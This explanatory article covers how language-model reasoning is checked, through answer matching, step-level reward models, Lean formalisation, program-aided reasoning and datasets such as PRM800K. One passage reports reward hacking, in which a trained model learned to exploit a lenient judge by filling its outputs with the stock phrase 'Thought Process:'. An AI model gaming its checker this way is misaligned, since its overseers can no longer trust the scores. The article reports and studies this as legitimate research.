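# Checking the reasoning of language models: ground truth, unfamiliar problems and expert demonstrations

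## What checking a chain of reasoning involves

A large language model is a program that learns from a lot of text to predict what comes next. Given a problem, a current model usually writes out a chain of steps before answering. The steps are in ordinary prose, sometimes with mathematical notation, and anyone can read them. Verifying them is harder because a computer can't run an English paragraph the way it runs a program. Researchers therefore use various checkers. A checker is any procedure, carried out by a person or a machine, that accepts, rejects or scores a piece of reasoning.

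Suppose a shop has three boxes of 12 pens and gives away 6 pens. How many remain? A correct solution is "Three boxes of 12 make 36 pens, and 36 less 6 is 30, so 30 pens remain." A flawed solution is "Three boxes of 12 make 34 pens, and 34 less 6 is 30, so 30 pens remain." The flawed solution contains two mistakes that cancel, since 3 × 12 is 36 and 34 − 6 is 28. Anyone who checks only the final answer will mark both solutions correct.

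### Four kinds of check

Comparing the final answer with the correct one takes the least work of any check. It needs a single piece of ground truth (what is correct, known independently of the model), here the number 30, and it doesn't examine anything above the last line. How often it misses flawed reasoning depends on the problems and on the model. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports an early hand count for one model's answers to 100 competition problems. About 8% of the correct answers had wrong or incomplete reasoning. At the hardest level the figure was 30%, though it rests on at most 20 problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) is a collection of more than 5,000 model-written proofs with human grades. When graders required a correct proof as well as a correct answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and OpenAI's o3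 lost almost 30%.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such cases into six types, some of them similar to the pen example. One solution finds x = −5 when the correct value is 5, but the question asks only for |x|. Another reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes. In a "miracle step", the correct value appears after confused reasoning, with no derivation. The researchers suspect that the model has memorized these answers. When they made it answer without any working, the correct answer was among its top 64 guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% for the other types. They concede that this is a correlation, but it fits the idea that the model sometimes has the answer before it reasons.

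Judging each step would catch both mistakes about the pens, but it requires a verdict on every line, often from an expert. A process reward model learns from such verdicts to score single steps. It is one kind of learned verifier (a checker that is itself a trained model). Its builders must first decide what a step is and what a label means. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish labels for a step's correctness from labels for its value, the chance that it leads to the right answer. The line "34 − 6 = 30" fails on correctness but might well pass on value, since the answer came out right.

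Longer chains of reasoning are also harder to check, because the checker can make a mistake at every step. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calculates that a checker that wrongly faults 0.1% of sound steps will pass a sound 60-step proof 94% of the time. If it wrongly faults 1%, it will pass the same proof only a little over half the time. Checking each line separately may also miss a fact that the solution leaves out. For example, if the shop also had a fourth box, the arithmetic in the correct solution would still be right, but the answer would be wrong.

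Judging the whole argument means asking whether the steps together establish the conclusion. The ground truth is an expert's verdict on the complete text. A judge, meaning a general-purpose language model prompted to score an answer or a proof, can stand in for the expert, though less reliably. It may detect the fourth box, but it may also be too lenient about gaps. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a model-based checker and a stronger judge, GPT-5.4, disagreed about 17 solutions, which the researchers then read. The checker had accepted ten solutions that omitted an important step and rejected two valid ones because they reused a pattern of reasoning without spelling out the analogy.

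The remaining option is to translate the reasoning into a formal language and run a proof checker. Most of this work uses Lean, whose kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every inference obeys the rules. Translation by an AI system is called autoformalisation. This method needs no answer key, but someone has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, even if the proof exists only in Lean. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, lists several formal statements that do not match the intended problem. One concerns a question of the mathematician Paul Erdős about the smallest triangle among a set of points. The formal version used signed areas and let corners coincide, so it was no longer about the smallest area of three distinct points.

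Another, less obvious gap is that a formal check can confirm the answer without testing the reasoning. The natural formal version of the pen problem is 3 × 12 − 6 = 30, which Lean can verify at once, but the sound solution and the flawed one both end in that statement. To test the reasoning, the translation has to follow it line by line, and Lean will then reject the flawed step 3 × 12 = 34. *ProofGap* (2026) lists the possible causes of a rejection: an error in the argument, an error in the translation, or the proof-writing model's failure to prove a goal that was true and provable.

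### Why prose has no interpreter

When a model writes its reasoning as a program, an interpreter (the software that executes code) determines what each symbol means, but when the reasoning is in prose, the reader has to work out the meaning. Suppose the problem had said only that the shop "gives away 6". A reader would take this to mean 6 pens, since there are only three boxes to give away, and probably wouldn't notice that they had made a choice.

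Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, had to make such choices explicit. They built a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean and studied it in an undergraduate linear algebra course. They found that a term may have several possible referents, that a sentence may state a claim or only announce a plan, and that it may be unclear which claims depend on which. Students also omit context that everyone in the class knows. A student who writes P = UΣV means matrices, but the software could treat the letters as ordinary numbers. Proofs in Lean also require much smaller steps than people write.

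These difficulties produced errors in both directions. Of 56 fully correct proofs, the tool marked 11 as containing an error. Experts also judged the translation unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps, which are the ones a checker is meant to find, but for only 18 of 1,038 correct steps. In 12 cases the translator had silently corrected a student's mistake, such as a missing transpose, because Lean would not otherwise accept the statement.

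Human readers do not always agree on which missing steps they may fill in either. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, asked five mathematicians to grade one AI-written proof. An important deduction rested on the words "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply". Four of the five found that acceptable, one did not, and debate did not settle the disagreement. An expert's verdict is often the best ground truth available for a written proof, but experts can disagree on borderline cases.

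### False acceptance and the base rate

A checker can accept wrong reasoning (a false acceptance) or reject sound reasoning (a false rejection). The probability that accepted reasoning is sound depends on how often the checker makes each error and on what share of all the reasoning it checks is sound.

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of sound proofs and 10% of unsound ones. If 200 of 1,000 proofs are sound, it accepts 180 sound proofs and 80 unsound ones, so 69% of the proofs it accepts are sound. If only 10 of the 1,000 are sound, it accepts 9 sound proofs and 99 unsound ones, so just 8% of the proofs it accepts are sound. The percentage falls because more of the proofs are unsound, even though the checker is as accurate as before on each kind.

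Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, puts the rule compactly. Write β for the share of sound proofs that a checker accepts and α for the share of unsound ones. Then

odds of soundness after acceptance = odds before × β/α.

In the example β/α is 9, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4, and odds of 1 to 99 into 1 to 11, or about 8%. A second checker with the same rates would multiply the odds by 9 again and raise the 8% to 45% if its errors were independent of the first checker's. Models' errors are often correlated, however. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading judges together provide about as much information as two independent ones would.

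Real checkers can also do much worse than 90 and 10. On a set of 500 competition problems, according to the same survey, one model-based checker accepted 33.6% of incorrect responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Its β/α is about 2.5, so if 20% of the responses were correct, only 38% of those it accepted would be. Programs that match final answers tend instead to reject correct responses. A crude one may treat "0.5" and "1/2" as different, and in one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

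The base rate matters most on open research problems. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open, and its built-in model checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. At most 637 of the 700 answers could therefore have been flawed, so the checker passed more than a fifth of the flawed ones. Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a misreading of the problem, often a trivial one, and only 13 solved the problem Erdős intended.

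Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, report a newer and larger run, on about 3,800 open problems drawn from research papers. Their system flagged 485 outputs as promising, and they estimate that it solved 214 problems, though this estimate relies partly on language models' assessments. For the 420 problems from papers at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, they counted only results that the original papers' authors had confirmed. Four results, from 41 flagged outputs, met this standard, and for two of them the authors had reviewed only the main idea. That is about 1% of the 420 problems, although the true number of solutions could be higher. Nobody systematically reviewed the outputs that the system did not flag, so its rate of false rejection is unknown.

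### How a model learns to reason

A base model has learned only to predict text. It can plausibly continue a half-written solution because its training text contains many solutions, but it has not been trained to follow instructions or get answers right.

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which the model learns to reproduce example texts. A demonstration is an example in which an expert or a stronger model works through a piece of reasoning. The correct solution to the pen problem could be one. After training on thousands of demonstrations, the model tends to produce the same kind of reasoning.

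Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores rather than example text to copy. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. When the check is automatic, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A score that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward.

The method saves much expert labour, but it passes the checker's faults on to the model. An outcome reward treats the two pen solutions alike, so it reinforces "3 × 12 = 34" as much as the correct calculation. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random checking errors mostly slow learning down, while false acceptances that the model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one experiment they cite, the judge tended to accept stock opening phrases, and eventually 94% of the model's outputs consisted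 of the words "Thought Process:".

### When the solver or the checker meets something new

A model generalises if it performs well on inputs unlike those it was trained on, which the research papers call "out of distribution". For a solver, this means still reasoning soundly about a new field or an unusual form of question, and for a checker it means still telling sound reasoning from unsound when the subject, the style or the type of error is new to it. A solver could generalise further than its checker, for instance by finding a valid method that the checker does not recognise. Liu and colleagues find that many learned verifiers get worse when the domain, the difficulty or the format of the reasoning changes.

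A checker can become less reliable when only the solver changes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak solver, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. They attribute this to weak solvers contradicting themselves, while strong ones carry an early mistake through consistently, so the result looks like good work. In terms of the base-rate example, the stronger solver supplies more sound answers but also raises the false acceptance rate from 32% to 83%.

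Checkers also recognised fewer correct answers as problems got harder. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare solutions, and on hard problems the checker's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of false rejections. These are all fairly small or older models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The weakness itself is more likely to carry over, because a checker that relies on solving the problem again will struggle with problems it cannot solve.

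A claim that a model reasons well raises three questions. How did evaluators check its reasoning against ground truth, and what could that check have missed? How well do the solver and the checker each handle unfamiliar inputs? Did the model need expert demonstrations, or could it learn from judgments of its own attempts?

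## Reasoning written as a program and executed

Since prose has no interpreter, one option is to have the model write its reasoning as a program. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, did this with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. (PAL stands for program-aided language models.) The model reads a word problem and writes a Python program, and the Python interpreter runs the program to get the answer. For the pen problem, the program might be:

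```
boxes = 3
pens_per_box = 12
pens_given_away = 6
answer = boxes * pens_per_box - pens_given_away
```

The interpreter multiplies 3 by 12, subtracts 6 and returns 30. It will never get 34 for the product, so the flawed solution from the previous section can't arise this way. If the model wrote 34 in the program instead of 3 times 12, the interpreter would return 28, and comparing that with the correct answer would reveal the mistake.

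But the interpreter runs the program without checking it against the question. If the model misread the question as saying that the shop gives away 6 pens from each box, the last line would be `boxes * (pens_per_box - pens_given_away)`, and the program would run without an error and return 18. Gao and colleagues guarantee an accurate answer provided that the steps of the program are correct.

### The original results

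Gao and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model. The examples left out the final answers because the interpreter would compute them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Codex solved 72.0% with programs and 65.6% with prose reasoning. They then made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex solved 61.2% of these with programs and 23.1% with prose.

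Most of that gap seems to come from arithmetic. In 16 of 25 cases the researchers compared by hand, the prose reasoning was nearly the same for the small and the large numbers. When Codex had to write the code and work out the result itself, it solved only 23.2% of the original GSM8K problems. So the benefit came from the interpreter, which is as accurate with unfamiliar numbers as with familiar ones.

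The ground truth behind the GSM-Hard result has a weakness, though. For most questions, the researchers took a model-written program that had answered the original question correctly, put in the larger number and recorded the output as the reference answer. This assumes that any program that got the original answer right used a correct method. The researchers read 25 of the programs and found no errors, but the answer key still comes largely from the method under test. Some of the altered questions also make no sense. One describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and asks how many are yellow. A program that follows the question returns −46,593,607, again without raising an error.

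### Handing the logic to a solver

Logic puzzles are harder to write as a series of calculations, because solving them often means supposing something and then ruling it out. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, had the model describe the problem in formal notation and left the deduction to a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements. In one of their examples, Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show, and she downloads a show if and only if she binge-watches it. She does not download "Black Mirror". The model translates these statements into the notation, and the solver derives that "Black Mirror" is not popular.

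The table gives their results for GPT-4 on five tests. The last column gives the share of translations that the solver could run.

| Test | Prose reasoning | Logic-LM | Translations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (synthetic) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| ProofWriter (synthetic) | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering puzzles) | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
| FOLIO (written by experts) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
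| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

The solver helped on four of the five tests, but the score on the law school test, AR-LSAT, overstates how much. When a translation failed to run, the system fell back on prose reasoning, which happened for two thirds of the AR-LSAT questions. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists Logic-LM's score without the fallback as 19.6%, so more than half of its correct answers on that test came from prose. The last column also shows how much the translator depends on regular wording, since its translations ran for nearly all of the machine-generated text but only a third of the real exam.

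Some translations run but are wrong. In one puzzle, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and produced the constraint Dan > Eve. In another, it wrote "eastern wild turkey" as an object called "eastern" with the property of being a wild turkey, which did not fit the statements that followed. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) reports simpler errors. A model may write "like" in one formula and "likes" in the next, which a solver treats as unrelated predicates. It may also drop the word "all" or invent a premise.

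Solvers return error messages that a model can use to repair a translation, but the messages concern only its form. Ni and colleagues tested this kind of repair with GPT-4o on AR-LSAT. Three rounds raised the share of programs that ran from 88% to 98%. Among the programs that ran, however, the share with the right answer rose from 41% to 47% after two rounds, then fell to 37% after the third.

Their own method uses the solver to look for signs of a bad translation. The model drafts 20 plans and writes a program for each. An exam question has exactly one correct option, so the method discards any program that finds no correct option or more than one, then takes a vote among the answers from the rest. With GPT-4, this raised accuracy on AR-LSAT from 45% to 78%. The check needs no answer key, but it works only when a question is known to have exactly one correct answer, which is rare outside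 exams. A program that misreads the question also passes if it finds exactly one option correct, even if that option is wrong.

### Checking prose by translating it

In both methods the program or the solver produces the answer. Researchers have since used the same tools to check reasoning that a model writes in prose, with a second system translating and testing each step. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) does this outside mathematics, on biomedical questions, tax law and logic puzzles. It translates each step into first-order logic, a notation for objects, their properties and words like "all" and "some". A solver then determines whether the step contradicts what the system has already established, follows from it, or neither. If neither, a language model looks for a supporting premise in the source document or in common sense. If the premise it finds is not enough, the system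 marks the step as ungrounded.

In the worked example, a boy called Charlie, born in 2005, lives with his parent Bob. The first step restates these facts. The second step is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023, and to support it the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The third step is that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies for a benefit. This follows from a more generous rule in the document, which covers anyone under 21. Together, these steps imply that Charlie qualifies.

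The paper adds that the system would report a contradiction if the second step had been "at most 15". But someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15, so the solver could only find the claim unsupported by these formulas. A contradiction would need an additional premise, such as one stating that Charlie is older than 15.

VeriCoT can catch errors that comparing final answers would miss. In one logic puzzle, the model reached the right conclusion, but one step of its reasoning was that the mouse eats the tiger and nothing else eats anything, although according to the text, the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT marked that step as ungrounded.

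How strongly a pass indicates a right answer depends on the subject. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 45% of solutions to the ProofWriter puzzles passed, and 94% of those had the right answer, compared with 76% of all solutions. In tax law, 15% passed, and 87% of those were right, compared with 80% overall. On the biomedical questions, 25% passed, and 84% of those were right, compared with 81% overall. By the odds rule from the previous section, β/α is about 5 for the puzzles, 1.7 for tax law and 1.2 for biomedicine, where a pass is hardly evidence of a right answer. These figures measure correct answers rather than sound reasoning, so some of the rejected solutions probably had right answers but unsound reasoning.

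Part of the difficulty is that a language model supplies the premises and only a judge checks them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove that the translated steps follow from the premises, but not that the prose or the premises are correct. The checks were still somewhat useful for choosing demonstrations. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 47.5% on ProofWriter before training, 47.3% after training on randomly chosen solutions from Claude, and 51.1% after training on solutions that had passed the checks.

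The translation can also remove the error it should expose, as when Guo and colleagues' tool supplied a student's missing transpose. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that experts had marked as error-free, had a model make each step false, and gave both versions to eight systems that translate into Lean. If a prover could then prove the translation of a false step, the translator had hidden the error.

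One altered step starts from 3ˣ = 5 and has 51 where the correct number is 45. The translator Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. Kimina had correctly declared x to be a real number in the unaltered step.

All four specialised translators often hid errors, and Goedel, which translated correct steps best, was also the most likely to hide a false one. Cornish and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training translators to produce statements that Lean can prove. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hid errors less often. The same risk applies to whole proofs. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points out that Lean code that compiles may not be a faithful translation.

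*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) proposes a test that needs no reference translation. A model translates a rule into logic, then back into prose, then into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. The researchers applied it to 227 rules from Texas transport and wildlife law. A mismatch shows that some meaning was lost in translation, but a match is weaker evidence, because the later translations could preserve a misreading from the first.

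### Testing the parts of a program

Another way to check a program is to run it on inputs with known results. Liu and Xie (2026), in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, note that a program can run successfully and still be mathematically wrong. They therefore divide each problem into subproblems, have the model write a Python function for each, and run hidden tests on the functions.

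Two programs for a competition problem show why a program needs testing even when it runs and returns the reported answer. The problem asks how likely it is that nⁿ + 50 and n + 1 have no common factor greater than 1, for a random n in a very large range. Dividing nⁿ by n + 1 leaves the same remainder as dividing (−1)ⁿ by n + 1, so it is enough to check whether n + 1 shares a factor with 51 when n is even, or with 49 when n is odd. One program treats even and odd n separately and returns 265/357. The other uses 49 for every n and returns 6/7. Both run, and each output matches the answer reported with it. A test at n = 2 reveals the error in the second program, because 54 and 3 have the common factor 3 but its function returns 1.

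Liu and Xie used these tests as a training signal. They first taught a 9-billion-parameter model to write solutions in the required format by supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for passing tests and for correct answers, weighted so that a correct answer in the right format always earned more than a wrong one. On 400 problems, final-answer accuracy rose from 43.25% to 67.5%. The share of solutions that also passed every other check rose from 32.25% to 52.25%, so more than a fifth of the solutions with correct answers still failed another check. The model seems to have learned mostly the format from the demonstrations and improved its mathematics through the tests.

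The tests are a form of ground truth that someone has to supply. Liu and Xie confirmed that a reference program passed each set of tests and that faulty variants failed. There may be no reference program for a problem that nobody has solved.

### What fits a program

A program suits reasoning whose terms have exact meanings and whose rules are known in advance, such as calculating dates. Gao and colleagues asked a model for the date 24 hours after the sixteenth birthday of Jane, who was born on the last day of February 2001. When the model reasoned in prose, it wrote that February has 28 days but still answered 29 February 2017. The program used Python's calendar, which has no 29 February in 2017.

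Vague predicates are hard to translate into a program. If the question were whether the shop has enough pens left for a busy week, the program would need a number for "enough". With 25 the interpreter returns "true" and with 35 it returns "false", and the question gives no basis for choosing between them. Hedged statements are also hard to translate. VeriCoT could not translate the step "there might be jurisdictional implications" in a tax case, because it states a possibility rather than a fact.

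The interpreter also doesn't check the judgements a model puts into its program. *MuSR* (2023) includes stories from which the model must decide how to assign people to tasks. In the program-aided version, the model scores each person for skill and each pair for teamwork, and the program adds up the scores. The addition is reliable, but the difficult part is reading the story and choosing the scores.

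Questions that need background knowledge are a milder case. If a question asks how many vegetables are in a list that includes potatoes, a cabbage and three fridges, the model has to pick out the vegetables before Python can count them. Codex answered 96.7% of such questions correctly, compared with 73.0% when it reasoned in prose, because it had the background knowledge to identify the right items. If it had left out the cabbage, the program would still have run, but the count would have been wrong.

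Prose has none of these restrictions. It can express "might" and "enough", it covers any subject, and nobody has to build a formal model of tax law or friendship before the reasoning can start. Reasoning in prose also loses less accuracy than it used to. On AR-LSAT, Ni and colleagues found that Kimi-K2.5, a 2026 model, scored 95.7% in prose and 95.4% with their solver method. They also audited the test and found eight wrong answers in the key and one question that did not match its text, so even a method that made no mistakes would score only about 96%. The exam questions date from 1991 to 2016, and the model may have seen some of them in training, but on this test the solver method is no longer more accurate than prose.

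Program-aided reasoning still relies on words. When Gao and colleagues replaced the meaningful variable names in their examples with single letters, accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for reasoning written in prose. Adding English comments raised it to 69.0%. Variable names and comments don't affect how the program runs, but they help the model relate the program to the question.

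Reasoning in prose is not necessarily less rigorous. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2025) cites a debate in the philosophy of mathematics in which some argue that prose proofs can be fully clear and rigorous. However, such proofs lack a fixed set of rules that a machine can apply.

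## Labels on every step: the PRM800K experiment

A model can also learn to check reasoning written in prose, without anyone translating it into code. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built an early verifier of this kind at OpenAI and also created the GSM8K problems. They had one model write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution by its final answer alone. A second model learned to predict these labels from the text of the solutions. At test time the first model wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system returned the one that the verifier scored highest.

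This raised accuracy about as much as making the solver 30 times larger would have. But the verifier probably didn't examine the reasoning very closely. It still helped when it was much smaller than the solver, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a hint that it relied on coarse cues. Accuracy also stopped rising once the verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from, and fell with more. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

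*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether labels on the steps would do better than labels on final answers. The DeepMind team had annotators mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions to GSM8K problems, which gave 9,856 step labels. They then measured how often a system's answer was wrong, and how often its reasoning contained a mistake when the answer was right.

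| How the solver learned | How the system chose an answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From written solutions | Answer-trained verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From written solutions | Step-trained verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| From final answers | Answer-trained verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
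| From an answer-trained verifier's scores | Answer-trained verifier | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The solvers that learned without written solutions saw only five worked examples, in the prompt. They got nearly as many answers right as the others, so demonstrations mattered little for the answers, though they mattered more for the reasoning. For example, one solver that learned from final answers was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled six to get the right answer, 12.

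The last row is more surprising, because that solver had neither demonstrations nor step labels and still made few reasoning mistakes. The likely reason is that the answer-trained verifier had partly learned to judge steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. The 3.5% figure for reasoning mistakes could also be as low as 0.5% or as high as 6.5%, depending on how disagreements between annotators are treated, so the difference between the two kinds of verifier could easily be noise.

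### Making PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The model learned to put one step on each line by training on its own solutions that had reached the right answer. It needed no expert demonstrations to learn this format, although it had already trained on a large body of mathematical text that included worked problems.

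The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but misleading or unhelpful. For most of the project, they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route to the answer. To qualify, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and the researchers added more test questions, unannounced, during the work. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

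A verifier learns little from labels on obvious mistakes. The researchers therefore mostly picked solutions that had the wrong answer but a high score from the current verifier, since the verifier had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. They collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the verifier between rounds. In a separate, smaller experiment, they estimated that selecting solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

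### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

The trained process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Suppose it gives the two steps of the sound pen solution 0.98 and 0.97, and the two steps of the flawed one 0.05 and 0.90. The solutions then score 0.95 and 0.045, although both reach the answer 30. Multiplying the probabilities slightly penalises long solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and twenty give 0.67. Using the lowest step probability as the score instead made almost no difference to the results.

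Lightman and colleagues compared the verifiers using best-of-N selection. The solver writes N solutions to a problem, the verifier picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks that solution's final answer. With 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, the step-trained verifier picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems and the answer-trained verifier for 72.4%. Taking the most common answer, without a verifier, gave 69.6%. The step-trained verifier's lead grew with N. For one trigonometry problem, the step-trained verifier found a correct solution even though only about one in a thousand of the solver's attempts succeeded.

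The two verifiers had learned from different solutions, so the labels alone might not explain the difference between them. The researchers therefore ran a smaller comparison in which the large step-trained verifier replaced the human labellers, and every small verifier learned from the same solutions. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Labels based on matching the final answer gave the worst. A single label for each whole solution, "correct" only if the large verifier accepted every step, gave results in between. Answer matching therefore does worse than step labelling partly because it accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and partly because one label for a whole solution doesn't locate the mistake.

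These results seem to conflict with those of Uesato and colleagues, who found little difference in final-answer accuracy between training with step labels and training with answer labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute the conflict to the number of labels. Their own curves support this explanation, because a small set of step labels did about as well as a large set of answer labels.

However, the 78.2% is a share of right answers, and best-of-N doesn't test whether the chosen reasoning is sound. The paper prints several flawed solutions that the reward model accepted. In two of them, the wrong step looks like ordinary, competent work. One states that a sequence repeats every 12 terms when it repeats every 10. The other counts the ways of swapping a ball but overlooks that one player can return either of two, so it gets half the correct count.

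### Fresh exam questions

As a test on unfamiliar inputs, the researchers took questions from exams released after they had compiled the model's training text. Three were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American students take for university credit, and the rest came from the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions. The solver wrote 100 solutions to each question. (The paper's text gives the total as 224 questions, but its table adds up to 234.)

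| Exam | Questions | Step-trained verifier | Answer-trained verifier | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The step-trained verifier came first on every exam, even in chemistry and physics, although its step labels covered only mathematics. The answer-trained verifier did worse than a plain vote on all three AP exams and beat it only on the AMC questions, which are the most like its training problems. This is decent evidence that training on step labels transfers better to unfamiliar problems, but the samples are small. In physics, the step-trained verifier beat the vote by two questions. The shift from training was also mild, because the questions, though new, were ordinary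 exam questions and the same model wrote all the solutions.

### Labels without labellers

Few groups could pay for 800,000 human labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an estimate. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a model finish it several times, and counted how many of the continuations reached the known answer. The "soft" label for the step is

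correct continuations / all continuations,

and the "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation is correct and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model samples eight continuations from the false step "Three boxes of 12 make 34 pens". Five go on to 34 − 6 = 28. Two correct the total to 36 and finish with 30. One makes a second mistake and writes 34 − 6 = 30. Three of the eight reach the right answer, so the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1, which marks the false step as correct. A sound step can also get a 0 if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model and all eight continuations fail.

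Sampling more continuations doesn't help. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, a step gets a hard label of 1 from N continuations with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.1, that is 34% for four continuations, 57% for eight and 81% for sixteen, so a false step is more likely to be mislabelled as N grows. And if the model reaches the right answer 10% of the time, the count of successes alone can't show whether it is continuing from a sound step or recovering from a false one. Wang and colleagues saw something like this when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more.

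*OmegaPRM*, the method in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), saves computation by using binary search to find the first mistake in a solution. It samples continuations from the middle of the solution. If any of them reaches the correct answer, it searches the second half next, and otherwise the first half. A 16-step solution therefore takes about four rounds instead of 16. But if even one continuation recovers from an earlier mistake, the search moves past that mistake and misses it.

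Estimated labels still made useful verifiers. When Wang and colleagues used their verifier as a reward in reinforcement learning, it raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while an answer-trained verifier raised it to 31.3%. On a Hungarian school-leaving exam, a small test of unfamiliar questions, solutions picked by the step verifier scored nine points higher out of 100 than those picked by the answer-trained one. Their verifier also beat one trained on PRM800K in best-of-N selection on MATH. They suggested this was because they had four times as much data and because labels on GPT-4's solutions transfer badly to other models' solutions.

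### Finding the first mistake

Best-of-N grades only answers, so it couldn't settle whether that explanation was right. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the checking directly. The researchers collected 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder, Olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first mistake in each solution. The researchers kept a label only if three annotators agreed, and discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement, so the most debatable cases are probably missing.

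Annotators found mistakes in 3.5% of the solutions with the right answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. This undermines the assumption behind estimated labels, because on the hardest problems a continuation that reaches the right answer is weak evidence that the reasoning before it was sound.

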